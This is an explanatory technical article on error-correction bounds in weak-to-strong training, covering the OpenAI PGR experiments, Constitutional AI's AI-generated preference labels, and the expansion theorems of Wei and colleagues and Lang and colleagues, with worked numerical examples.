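# Can a Model Correct the Labels It Learns From? Error-Correction Bounds for Weak-to-Strong Training and Self-Generated Value Labels

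## Training a model on another model's labels

Weak-to-strong training teaches a machine-learning model from labels that a less accurate model produced. A classifier ordinarily learns from examples that people have labelled by hand. Hand labelling is slow and expensive, and on some tasks people cannot judge the answers reliably, so developers often have another model write the labels. The trained model sometimes copies the mistakes in those labels and sometimes ends up more accurate than the labels. Theorists have proved several results about when the trained model is more accurate. These results are also relevant to a method for training AI assistants in which a language model judges responses by written principles and a later model learns from those judgements.

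### A supervisor, a student and a film review

The supervisor is the model or rule that produces the labels, and the student is the model that learns from them. The supervisor's labels are called pseudolabels because they may be wrong. The true labels are given by the target function, which is the function the student should learn to compute.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses the example of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The supervisor is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" occurs more often. Otherwise it gives no label. A negative review that opens "an incredible waste of two hours" gets the pseudolabel "positive". Among the reviews that the rule labels, the share whose pseudolabel differs from the true label is the supervisor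 error rate, written α.

The rule makes the same mistake every time the same words appear, so a larger collection of reviews only adds more copies of that mistake. Labels flipped at random would instead tend to cancel out over many similar reviews.

What a student learns from such labels depends on its hypothesis class, the set of functions that training can choose among. A bag-of-words classifier gives every word a weight and adds the weights up. Training can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative one on "horrible" and zero on everything else, in which case the student reproduces the rule exactly, including its errors. Another kind of classifier draws a linear boundary through sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes to represent a text's meaning, and has no access to single words. Reviews that call a film a waste of two hours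 have embeddings close to those of other hostile reviews, most of which the rule labels correctly, and a linear boundary has trouble separating the two groups. When Lang and colleagues trained such a student, it made fewer errors than the rule on negative reviews, though slightly more on positive ones. Both students learn from the same pseudolabels, so a theory that considers only the labels and their error rate cannot distinguish between them.

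### The experiment that prompted the theory

Much of the recent theory responds to an experiment at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves, and put a small language model in the place of the people. Their design has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels (that is, continue its training on one narrow task), then collect its predictions on examples that it did not train on. These are the pseudolabels.
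2. Fine-tune a much larger model on the pseudolabels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy serves as a ceiling.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, with the weakest at about the level of GPT-2. To compare tasks, the team defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

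PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling model. If the supervisor were right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR would be 0.5.

On 22 language datasets, all converted to two-way classification, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median was about 25%. Adding a confidence loss, a term in the training objective that rewards confidence in the student's own predictions even where the pseudolabels contradict them, raised that median to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size.

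The worst results came from reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two assistant responses human raters preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task is the closest of the three kinds to judging conduct, so the headline figures from the language datasets are a poor guide to what happens with labels about values.

There is also evidence that the students were starting to copy their supervisors. In reward modelling with a large gap between the two models, the student's accuracy against true labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have added around 5 percentage points of PGR there and 15 on the language datasets, but finding the peak requires true labels. Burns and colleagues warn that their setting may make the method look more effective than it would be with future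 models. The large models had probably seen similar tasks in pretraining, and nothing in pretraining had taught them to imitate small models, whereas a future model may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including the errors.

As of 2026, students can come close to the ceiling on some benchmarks, but the methods have not carried over to production training. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models and a dataset of chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then searched for better methods and reached 0.97. When one of the agents' methods was tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production setup, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method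 scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network on the supervisor's internal activations to predict which pseudolabels were correct, and kept only the most trustworthy. In five of eight settings on general-knowledge questions, their students were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on true labels, and in one they were better.

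Both projects used true labels indirectly. The agents received a PGR score, computed from true labels, each time they submitted predictions, and the trust network needs labelled data from a related task. So neither result shows that someone with only pseudolabels can bring a student to the ceiling.

### Where a model's own judgements become labels

In the OpenAI experiment the supervisor was a smaller model, but a supervisor can also be a close relative of the student. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. Anthropic started with an assistant that had been trained with human feedback to be helpful but not harmless, so it would often comply with harmful requests.

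In the first stage, critique and revision, the assistant answered a prompt written to provoke harmful output. The researchers then told it to criticise its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and to rewrite the answer accordingly. They collected four successive revisions for each prompt and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. At this stage, the model's judgement shaped the training data as text to imitate, not yet as labels.

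In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt, and a feedback model judges them. The feedback model receives the conversation, both responses and a multiple-choice question based on one principle, such as which response is less harmful. The probabilities it assigns to the two options become the training targets for a preference model, which scores responses. The preference model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons on harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write responses that score well.

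Each AI comparison is a value label, a pseudolabel that marks which of two responses is better, or whether a response is acceptable, by some standard of conduct. The feedback model is the supervisor and the preference model is its student. For most runs, the feedback model was a plain pretrained language model. In the variant where it wrote out its reasoning before answering, the researchers used the helpful assistant instead. Unlike in the GPT-2 and GPT-4 arrangement, the student does not have to be larger or more capable than the supervisor.

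Bai and colleagues tested models on 221 response pairs that Anthropic researchers had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models could pick the better response in well over 90% of the pairs, so the label error rate α on that set was below 0.10 if the researchers' ranking is taken as the true label. But the pairs were too easy to be informative, so the team wrote 217 harder ones. The arithmetic below uses an error rate of 0.10 as a round number, not as an estimate for the labels that went into training.

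### Corrected errors and new errors

A student that fits the pseudolabels perfectly gives every input the supervisor's label, so its error is exactly α. Training on pseudolabels pushes the student towards this perfect fit, and Burns and colleagues note that plain fine-tuning with unlimited data should reach it, giving a PGR of zero. The student can therefore improve on the supervisor only if it fits the pseudolabels imperfectly.

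Several things can cause that failure. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations by the advantage they give the student: a richer hypothesis class than the supervisor's, heavier regularization (which penalizes complicated solutions), or early stopping of training. The paper then examines whether a student with none of these advantages could still outperform its supervisor, a case that matters for models trained on labels from similar models. It suggests sample size as a possible cause. In linear regression on *m* pseudolabelled inputs, the smallest solution that fits the data lies in an *m*-dimensional subspace, which may not contain an exact copy of the supervisor.

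But whether a poor fit is an improvement depends on where the student departs from the pseudolabels. A student that misclassifies reviews at random also fails to reproduce the rule, but that doesn't make it more accurate.

Call the share of inputs on which the trained student's output differs from the pseudolabel the disagreement. The obvious way to get from disagreement to true error is the triangle inequality. If the student is wrong on some input, then either it differs from the pseudolabel there, or it matches a pseudolabel that is itself wrong. Hence

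student error ≤ disagreement + α.

This bound is a weak baseline that any useful theorem has to improve on. Its right-hand side is never smaller than α, so it cannot show that the student improved on its supervisor. It also gets worse as the student disagrees more with the supervisor, even though the student has to disagree to correct any errors.

Counting corrected and new errors separately shows what the inequality leaves out. Let K be the share of inputs where the pseudolabel is wrong and the student is right (corrected errors), and N the share where the pseudolabel is right and the student is wrong (new errors). Every input falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the pseudolabel is right and whether the student is right. The numbers in brackets are from an invented example with α = 0.10, K = 0.06 and N = 0.02.

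| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Pseudolabel right** | 1 − α − N (0.88) | N (0.02) |
| **Pseudolabel wrong** | K (0.06) | α − K (0.04) |

Adding up the right-hand column gives the student's error:

student error = α − K + N.

With two possible labels, student and pseudolabel differ exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong, so

disagreement = K + N.

(With three or more labels, both can be wrong in different ways. The first equation survives and the second does not.) Now eliminate either K or N:

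student error = α − disagreement + 2N

student error = disagreement + α − 2K

In the example, disagreement is 0.08 and the student's error is 0.06. The first form gives 0.10 − 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.06, and the second gives 0.08 + 0.10 − 0.12 = 0.06. The triangle inequality gives an upper bound of 0.18, which is the second form with K set to zero. Setting K to zero amounts to assuming that the student corrected nothing.

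The gain is the supervisor's error minus the student's, which equals K − N, or 0.04 here. The student beats its supervisor exactly when K exceeds N, that is, when the student is right in more than half of the cases where the two disagree.

These identities also help interpret some measurements from the 2023 experiment. Burns and colleagues found that after plain fine-tuning, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Disagreement was therefore smaller than α, so the errors the student kept, α − K, outnumbered the new ones it made. In a few settings with the confidence loss, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy, so disagreement exceeded student error. By the second form, this can happen only if 2K > α, which means those students had corrected more than half of their supervisors' mistakes. The team also found that larger students copied fewer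 of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to copy them.

All of those readings relied on true labels. Without them, a developer can still measure disagreement by comparing the student's outputs with the pseudolabels, and might estimate α from a small audited sample. But the developer can't tell from these two numbers whether the student is more or less accurate than the pseudolabels. With α = 0.10 and disagreement of 0.08, the student's error is 0.02 if every disagreement is a correction and 0.18 if every disagreement is a new mistake.

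A theorem about correction must therefore bound N from above or K from below, using an assumption about something other than these two error counts. Expansion theorems use assumptions about how wrongly labelled inputs are distributed among correctly labelled neighbours. The misfit theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) replaces error counts with squared distances and derives its bound from the geometry of the student's hypothesis class.

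## Expansion: how correctly labelled neighbours correct wrong labels

Suppose a supervisor mislabels one film review but labels a dozen paraphrases of it correctly. A student that gives all thirteen texts the same label disagrees with the fewest of the supervisor's labels when that label is correct. Expansion theorems generalize this example. They bound the student's error when mislabelled inputs have many correctly labelled neighbours and training makes the student treat neighbours alike.

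### Origins in co-training

The idea goes back to co-training, which Blum and Mitchell proposed in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998) for classifying web pages with very few hand labels. They described each page in two ways, by its own words and by the words in links to it, and assumed that either description (or "view") was enough to determine the label. A classifier that uses link text might learn that links containing "my advisor" lead to faculty home pages. Its confident predictions then become training labels for a classifier that uses the page's text, and vice versa.

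Blum and Mitchell represented the data as a graph with page texts on one side, link texts on the other, and an edge between any two that occur together. If the page text and the link text each determine the label, everything in a connected part of the graph has the same label, so one hand-labelled example is enough for the whole part. Their main guarantee needed a stronger assumption, that among pages with the same label, the words on a page are statistically independent of the words in the links to it. Under this assumption, a learning algorithm that tolerates random label noise can use unlabelled pages alone to improve a barely useful classifier to any desired accuracy. Blum and Mitchell thought this conclusion was strong enough to cast doubt on the assumption. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester later proved an error bound in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* that justifies training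 the two classifiers to agree on unlabelled data.

In 2004 Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced independence with a much weaker condition. Each view has a set of inputs that its classifier confidently labels positive. The positive class is ε-expanding if, for any two such sets,

P(exactly one classifier is confident) ≥ ε × min{P(both are confident), P(neither is confident)}.

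The condition guarantees that there are examples one classifier has labelled and the other has not. In an example from Balcan and colleagues, the data form clusters in each view, and each cluster in one view occurs with only three clusters in the other, so the views are far from independent. But if the connections between clusters are spread widely enough, labels still pass from cluster to cluster over several rounds until they cover the class.

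Their proof assumes that the classifiers are never both confident and wrong. They relaxed this assumption in a simulation with 5,000 clusters per class, where a small share of the connections led to the wrong class. Wrong labels spread along with correct ones, and overall accuracy rose for some rounds before it fell.

A theory of weak supervision has to allow for wrong labels. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) proved a guarantee that does. The paper first appeared in October 2020, three years before the OpenAI experiment, and deals with self-training, in which a model's predictions on unlabelled data become the training labels, or pseudolabels, for a new model. The theorem depends on the supervisor only through its pseudolabels, so it also applies when the supervisor is a smaller model.

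### Neighbourhoods, expansion and separation

For each input x, let B(x) be its set of variants. Wei and colleagues include everything within a small distance r of some transformed copy of x, such as a slightly blurred image. For text, the variants could be paraphrases. Two inputs are neighbours if they share a variant. The neighbourhood N(V) of a set V consists of the members of V and all their neighbours.

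A class consists of all inputs with the same true label. Write Pᵢ(V) for the share of class i that lies in V. The class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every set V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a also satisfies

Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{c · Pᵢ(V), 1}.

With c = 6, for instance, the neighbours of any 2% of the negative reviews must make up at least 12% of the negative reviews. The condition covers every set up to size a, so a single isolated group of reviews is enough to violate it.

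The consistency loss R(G) of a classifier G is the share of inputs x that G labels differently from at least one variant x′ in B(x).

Separation requires the target function G* to satisfy R(G*) < μ. If μ = 0.005, fewer than 5 inputs in 1,000 have a variant with a different true label. Without a condition like this, consistency would be harmful, because a student that gave neighbours the same label would have to mislabel many of them.

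### The pseudolabel theorem

The theorem has four premises:

- The supervisor mislabels less than a third of each class. Let ā be the largest share that it mislabels in any class.
- Every class satisfies (ā, c̄)-expansion for some c̄ > 3. The bound uses c, the smaller of c̄ and 1/ā.
- The classes are separated, with R(G*) < μ.
- The student minimises the weighted sum

(c + 1)/(c − 1) × disagreement + 2c/(c − 1) × R(student).

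Under these premises,

student error ≤ 2α/(c − 1) + 2cμ/(c − 1).

Without the consistency term, the student could copy the supervisor. According to a post from the Stanford AI Lab, a network can reduce its loss on the pseudolabels to zero by scaling up the supervisor's scores.

The bound follows from a lemma that holds for every classifier, whether or not it minimises anything:

error ≤ (c + 1)/(c − 1) × disagreement + 2c/(c − 1) × consistency loss − α.

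The target function disagrees with the pseudolabels on a fraction α of the inputs, and its consistency loss is below μ, so the right-hand side for the target function is at most 2α/(c − 1) + 2cμ/(c − 1). The student minimises the right-hand side, since subtracting the constant α does not change which classifier is best. Its value for the student is therefore no higher than this bound, and by the lemma neither is the student's error.

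This last step compares the student with the target function, so it assumes realizability, meaning that the target function is among the classifiers training can choose. If the student's hypothesis class excludes the target, the lemma still bounds the student's error, but only by the lowest value that any member of the class attains.

For a supervisor with α = 0.10 and μ = 0.005, the bound depends on c as follows:

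| c | 2α/(c − 1) | 2cμ/(c − 1) | Bound on student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.015 | 0.115 |
| 3.5 | 0.080 | 0.014 | 0.094 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.033 |

At c = 6, the theorem guarantees that the student makes at most slightly more than half as many errors as its supervisor. At c = 3.5, it guarantees an improvement of only 0.6 percentage points, which few developers would notice. At c = 3, it guarantees no improvement, because the factor 2/(c − 1) equals 1 and the bound cannot fall below α. With these values of α and μ, the bound drops below 0.10 only when c exceeds about 3.33.

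The table stops at 10 because c cannot exceed 1/ā. If the supervisor's errors fall evenly across the classes, then ā = α = 0.10 and the limit is 10. If there are two equally large classes and all the errors fall in one, ā is 0.20 and the limit is 5, however many neighbours the inputs have.

### Why a consistent student cannot keep many errors

This argument rearranges a simplified case that Wei and colleagues use to illustrate their proof. Suppose the student is perfectly consistent and disagrees with at most a fraction α of the pseudolabels. The target function disagrees with exactly α of them, so this only requires the student to fit the pseudolabels at least as well as the target function does. Call an input a surviving error if the supervisor and the student both get it wrong, and let s be the share of such inputs. Then s = α − K, where K is the share of inputs that the supervisor gets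 wrong and the student corrects.

1. By expansion, the surviving errors and their neighbours within the same class make up at least cs of all inputs. The supervisor mislabels only α of all inputs, so at least cs − α of them are neighbours that it labelled correctly.
2. Each of these neighbours has a variant in common with some surviving error. A perfectly consistent student gives both inputs the label that it gives to this variant. The label is wrong for the surviving error, and the neighbour has the same true label, so the student gets the neighbour wrong too. Since the pseudolabel there is right, this is a new error. Hence N ≥ cs − α.
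3. The student also disagrees with the supervisor on the errors that it corrected, which make up α − s of the inputs. Its total disagreement is therefore at least (cs − α) + (α − s) = (c − 1)s.
4. Disagreement is at most α, so s ≤ α/(c − 1).

That limits the surviving errors. The new errors cannot outnumber them, because N + K is at most α and K = α − s, so N ≤ s. The student's error, s + N, is therefore at most 2α/(c − 1), the theorem's bound with μ = 0.

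If α = 0.10, c = 6 and a student keeps errors on 3% of the inputs, the neighbourhoods of those inputs cover at least 18% of the data. The supervisor correctly labelled inputs in these neighbourhoods that make up at least 8% of the data, and the student gets them wrong. The student also corrected 7%, so it disagrees with at least 15% of the pseudolabels. It therefore fits the pseudolabels worse than a student with every answer right, which would disagree with only 10%. The break-even point is 2% surviving errors, where the student can make new errors on 2% of the inputs and still fit the pseudolabels as well as the target function does.

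The number 3 also follows from this count. At c = 3 and α = 0.10, the student could keep half of the supervisor's errors, correct the other half and add as many new errors as it corrected. It would disagree with 10% of the pseudolabels, as the target function does, and still be wrong on 10% of the inputs. The premises allow this student, so they do not guarantee improvement.

Real students are not perfectly consistent, so in the full proof Wei and colleagues set aside the inputs on which the student changes its answer between variants, run the count on the rest, and add a term to the bound for the excluded inputs. The proof also needs less expansion than the stated premise, because it requires only that every sizeable subset of the *mislabelled* inputs has enough correctly labelled neighbours. Inputs far from any mistake do not matter.

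### Recovering the classes without labels

Another theorem in the same paper uses no pseudolabels at all. It assumes (½, c)-expansion for some c > 1, so the condition now covers every set of up to half a class. The learner looks for the classifier with the lowest consistency loss. A classifier that gave every input the same label would have a loss of zero and be useless, so the learner may only choose a classifier G that assigns each label to a share of inputs greater than max{2/(c − 1), 2} × R(G). If the smallest true class also makes up more than max{2/(c − 1), 2} × μ of the data, then

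error ≤ max{c/(c − 1), 2} × μ.

With c = 1.5 and μ = 0.005 the bound is 0.015, provided that every class holds more than 2% of the data.

If a classifier gives part of a class one label and the rest another, expansion guarantees that many inputs lie close to the dividing line and have variants on the other side, which get a different label. A dividing line between two separated classes passes close to very few inputs. The most consistent classifier that still uses all the labels therefore divides the data approximately along the true classes.

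The learner cannot tell which class is which, because swapping "positive" and "negative" everywhere leaves the consistency loss unchanged. Wei and colleagues therefore count errors only after renaming the labels in whichever way fits best. With film reviews, a few hand labels would show which name belongs to which class, but with labels such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", a swap would be the worst possible result.

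The supervisor's error rate does not appear in this bound, and c only has to exceed 1. The pseudolabel theorem needs a higher threshold because wrong pseudolabels can, in the worst case, make a student worse than it would have been without them, but it requires expansion only for sets up to size ā. Wei and colleagues remark that if the data met the stronger expansion condition used in the bound without labels, a student trained on pseudolabels with a low consistency loss would have a similar guarantee. The pseudolabels would then be needed for little more than naming the classes.

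### Evidence that data expand

Wei and colleagues show that expansion holds for some simple distributions. Suppose each class is a Gaussian cloud in *d* dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1/√d in every direction, and two inputs are neighbours if they are within one standard deviation of each other. By a classical inequality, the set of a given size that expands least is the part of the cloud on one side of a flat cut. If that part contains half of the class, adding its neighbours brings it to about 84%, which is growth by a factor of roughly 1.7. The class therefore satisfies (0.5, 1.5)-expansion, which is enough for the theorem without labels. If neighbours can be three times as far apart, a part with 16% of the class grows to about 98%, a factor of 6. The pseudolabel theorem then applies as long as the supervisor mislabels no more than 16% of any class.

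A developer cannot check expansion by counting neighbours in a training set. In the same example with 10,000 dimensions, one standard deviation is 0.01, but two random draws are typically about 1.4 apart. Practically no two training examples are therefore neighbours, even though the distribution as a whole expands. Wei and colleagues extend the result to data that a sufficiently regular function generates from Gaussian noise, which is closer to how images might arise. They also convert their theorems into guarantees for finite training sets, where the number of unlabelled examples needed grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the dimension.

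For more realistic data they used BigGAN, an image generator that can produce as many neighbours as needed. They trained a classifier on generated images from ten broad categories such as dogs, cars and fruit, and it mislabelled 6.26% of the images. For each of 200 images per category, they searched the generator's output for a very similar image that the classifier got wrong. They found one for 20% of the images within a fixed distance, equivalent to changing each pixel by 0.024 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The neighbourhood of the mislabelled images was therefore about 3.2 times the size of the mislabelled set itself.

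A factor of 3.2 is only just above the threshold, and it describes the mislabelled images as a whole. The theorem requires the same expansion of every smaller set too, and some of those may have hardly any neighbours. The factor also depends on how far apart the researchers allowed neighbours to be, although they inspected the pairs and found them visually very similar. The search may also have missed some neighbours, so the true factor could be higher. The measurement therefore makes expansion plausible for these images but does not establish the value of c in the theorem.

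The evidence about the mechanism is more direct. The researchers used the classifier to label 10,000 new images per category, then trained a student on those labels with an added penalty for changing its answer under small, deliberately chosen changes to the image. The student was 95.69% accurate, and its error rate was almost a third lower than the classifier's. On mislabelled images that the search had found near the originals, the student was right 67% of the time, and more often the closer the image was to the original. This pattern would be expected if correctly labelled neighbours were correcting the wrong labels.

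Wei and colleagues also tested the parts of their objective separately. They trained a supervisor on one labelled image collection, used it to pseudolabel a different collection, and trained a student on those pseudolabels. In one of the six pairs of collections, the supervisor learned from plain handwritten digits and labelled digits on coloured backgrounds with 57.3% accuracy. A student trained on its pseudolabels alone reached 60.7%, and adding the consistency penalty raised this to 79.8%. Further changes, including one that let the student ignore some pseudolabels, raised it to 93.8%.

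Students improved in all six pairs. In three of them, the supervisor was wrong on more than 40% of the images, well above the theorem's limit of one third, so correction can evidently happen when the premises fail. When the researchers kept the consistency penalty but replaced the pseudolabels with a reward for confident predictions, accuracy fell below the original classifier's in five of the six pairs. This setup did not require every label to be used often enough, so it did not directly test the theorem for training without labels, but it suggests that consistency alone is a poor training signal on real images. However, the researchers used true labels to tune their settings.

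Later papers have kept the framework. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (2021) uses the same kind of expansion when the labelled and unlabelled data come from different subgroups of a class. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) proves a version in which some mistakes count more than others, and there too a parameter must exceed 3.

### How demanding the premises are

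The consistency loss is a worst-case measure. If a review has 1,000 paraphrases and the student changes its answer on just one, the whole review counts as inconsistent. With c = 6, each percentage point of consistency loss adds 2.4 points to the lemma's bound. Consider a supervisor that mislabels 10% of inputs and a student that disagrees with 10% of its pseudolabels, as the target function does. The lemma guarantees that this student is more accurate than the supervisor only if fewer than 2.5% of inputs have any variant that changes the student's answer.

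Neural networks rarely meet this standard without special training. Wei and colleagues used a penalty that relies on a single optimisation step to find a harmful change, so it can miss many such changes. Lang and colleagues cite evidence that training against worst-case changes does little to improve correction in practice and that students correct errors without it. They prove bounds that assume consistency only on average.

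The Stanford post also describes a trade-off in choosing the neighbourhood. Altering the inputs more heavily gives each input more neighbours, which increases c, but it also produces more variants whose true label has changed, which increases μ. Suppose a wider set of paraphrases raises c from 3.5 to 6 in the example with α = 0.10. The bound improves on 0.094 only if μ stays below 0.0225, meaning that fewer than 2.25% of the reviews have a "paraphrase" that turns praise into criticism.

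Supervisors that leave some data unlabelled further limit where the pseudolabel theorem applies. Lang and colleagues adapted the theorem to their film-review rule, which gives no label to reviews containing neither keyword. They found that the theorem applies only if the rule labels at least two thirds of the data, because the theorem limits supervisor error.

Errors in isolated groups are the most serious difficulty. Suppose 2% of reviews are sarcastic in a similar way, the supervisor mislabels every one of them, and none has a neighbour outside the group. A student can copy these labels without any inconsistency, and it then disagrees with fewer pseudolabels than the target function does, so minimising the weighted sum favours the errors. Similarly, according to the Stanford post, the assumptions may fail if a class consists of several subclasses with few connections between them.

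The lemma also implies something about the supervisor. A perfect copy of the supervisor has no disagreement and an error of α, and putting these values into the lemma gives

consistency loss of the supervisor ≥ (c − 1)α/c.

For α = 0.10 and c = 6, the theorem applies only if the supervisor changes its answer between variants on at least 8.3% of the inputs. Below that rate, its mistakes have too few correctly labelled neighbours. The theorem therefore does not guarantee correction when a supervisor makes the same mistake in every paraphrase, even if its overall error rate is low.

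## Expansion bounds for a weak supervisor and a strong student

The film-review rule labels only about 6% of reviews, far short of the two thirds that the self-training theorem requires. Lang and colleagues released a theory for supervisors like this rule in May 2024 and published the final version at NeurIPS later that year. In their theory, too, the student corrects wrong labels using correctly labelled neighbours, but the premises depend on which student is trained.

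### Wrong labels without random noise

Many theories of learning from bad labels assume that the mistakes are random, but this assumption fails when a rule or model mislabels the same inputs every time.

Earlier bounds for rule-written labels did not depend on the student. Lang and colleagues applied one, published by Fu and colleagues in 2020, to a simplified version of the film-review rule. The bound limits the student's error on the labelled reviews to 4α(1 − α), which is 0.36 when the supervisor's α is 0.10, and counts every unlabelled review as an error. So it cannot show that a student improves on the rule, or even does better than guessing on the unlabelled reviews.

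The new theory divides each true class into three parts. The negative reviews, for example, split into those the rule labels correctly, those it labels wrongly and those it leaves unlabelled. The theorems apply to each class separately, because a supervisor can be much worse on one class than on another. The film-review rule mislabels 11% of the negative reviews it labels and 33% of the positive ones. From here on, α, disagreement, K (corrected errors) and N (new errors) are shares of the labelled inputs in a single class, and α must be below one half.

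Two reviews are neighbours if one is a fluent paraphrase of the other. A student is consistent at a review if it gives the review and all its neighbours the same label.

### Which sets have to expand

Wei and colleagues stated their condition for every set of inputs up to a certain size. Lang and colleagues need expansion only for sets that the student's hypothesis class can generate. For each classifier in the class, take the correctly labelled inputs on which the classifier is both right and consistent, and call them its reliable set. The condition, (c, q)-expansion, covers every classifier whose reliable set makes up a share u of the correctly labelled inputs with u > q. For each of them,

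share of the wrongly labelled inputs that have a neighbour in the reliable set > c × u.

If c = 0.8 and a classifier is reliable on half of the correctly labelled negative reviews, then more than 40% of the wrongly labelled negative reviews must be paraphrases of reviews in that half. This requirement does not apply to reliable sets smaller than q.

This c compares a share of one group with a share of another, and it is at most 1. It is on a different scale from the c in the self-training theorem, which was a growth factor that had to exceed 3.

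### The correction bound

Under this condition, the theorem bounds the student's error on the labelled inputs of a class:

student error ≤ disagreement + α(1 − 3c/2) + [2α/(1 − 2α)] × inconsistent share.

The inconsistent share is the share of inputs on which the student is inconsistent. The side conditions are that the exempt size q is below ¾(1 − 2α) and that the share of inputs on which the student disagrees with the pseudolabel or is inconsistent is at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4.

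The first two terms resemble the triangle inequality bound, disagreement + α, except that expansion multiplies α by 1 − 3c/2. This multiplier is 1 when c = 0, so α is not reduced. It is negative when c exceeds 2/3, which makes the bound lower than the disagreement.

The last term grows with the share of inconsistent inputs. For α = 0.10, each percentage point of inconsistent inputs adds a quarter of a point to the bound. The bound has no separate term for separation, the requirement that neighbours rarely have different true labels. But poor separation raises either the inconsistent share or the number of errors, because if a review has a paraphrase with the opposite true label, a student that classifies both correctly is inconsistent there.

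For a fully consistent student the last term disappears, and the bound is below α only if disagreement is less than 3cα/2. With α = 0.10, c = 0.8 and disagreement of 0.10, the multiplier is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the bound is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. This guarantees an improvement of two percentage points. For the same α and c, improvement is guaranteed only when disagreement is below 0.12. The disagreement of 0.10 is well within the side condition's limit of (0.90 + 0.24)/4 = 0.285, and q can be anything below 0.60.

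Counting corrected errors makes the theorem easier to interpret. With two labels, the student's error equals disagreement + α − 2K. Comparing this with the bound for a consistent student shows that the theorem is equivalent to

K ≥ 3cα/4.

In the example K is at least 0.06, so the student has corrected at least 60% of the supervisor's mistakes. The lower bound on K follows from expansion in three steps:

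1. A fully consistent student's reliable set contains every correctly labelled input that the student gets right. That is a share 1 − N/(1 − α) of the correctly labelled inputs.
2. By expansion, at least c times this share of the wrongly labelled inputs have a neighbour in the reliable set. The student gives each of them the same label as its neighbour, and this label is right because both inputs belong to the same class. So K ≥ cα(1 − N/(1 − α)).
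3. Corrected and new errors together cannot exceed disagreement, so N is at most disagreement − K. Substituting this into step 2 gives K ≥ cα(1 − α − disagreement)/(1 − α − cα).

At the highest disagreement that the side condition allows, the last expression is exactly 3cα/4. At lower disagreement it is larger, so the simple formula gives away some of what the argument proves. In the example, K is at least 0.078 and the student's error at most 0.044, a little over half of the simple bound. Lang and colleagues prove a sharper version of their theorem that gives the same figure. For α = 0.10 and c = 0.8, the two versions compare as follows:

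| Disagreement | Simple bound | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.044 |
| 0.12 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| 0.15 | 0.130 | 0.104 |

The table starts at 0.08 because a fully consistent student's disagreement with the supervisor cannot be lower. By step 2, a student without new errors corrects at least cα = 0.08, and each new error raises disagreement by more than it lowers the required number of corrections. Lang and colleagues give the same intuition for their whole theory, that a student corrects the supervisor's mistakes when it cannot fit them without making further errors. As disagreement rises above this minimum, the guarantee weakens, because the additional disagreements may all be new errors.

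### The same labels, copied and corrected

Whether a dataset expands in this sense depends on the student. Lang and colleagues prove that the condition fails if the hypothesis class contains an exact copy of the supervisor. Suppose the rule labels a review correctly but mislabels one of its paraphrases. A copy of the rule gives the two texts different labels, so it is inconsistent at the review, and the review is not in its reliable set. The reliable set therefore has no wrongly labelled neighbours at all, and c is zero. (If that set is smaller than q, expansion requires nothing of it, but then the copy is inconsistent on so many inputs that it violates the theorem's side condition.)

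The bag-of-words student can copy the film-review rule in this way, while the sentence-embedding student has trouble doing so. Lang and colleagues trained both on the rule's labels and measured their accuracy on each part of the data:

| Reviews | Rule | Bag of words | Sentence embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled by the rule | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Positive, labelled by the rule | 67.1% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
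| Negative, unlabelled | – | 100% | 85.8% |
| Positive, unlabelled | – | 0% | 74.9% |
| All reviews | – | 50.1% | 81.8% |

The bag-of-words student exactly matched the rule's accuracy on the reviews the rule had labeled and called every other review negative. It did so because the bag-of-words class, unlike the embedding class, contains a perfect fit to the rule's labels, and training found it. Single words contain enough information to do well, since the same kind of classifier trained on true labels was 84.9% accurate, not far behind the embedding classifier's 89.4%.

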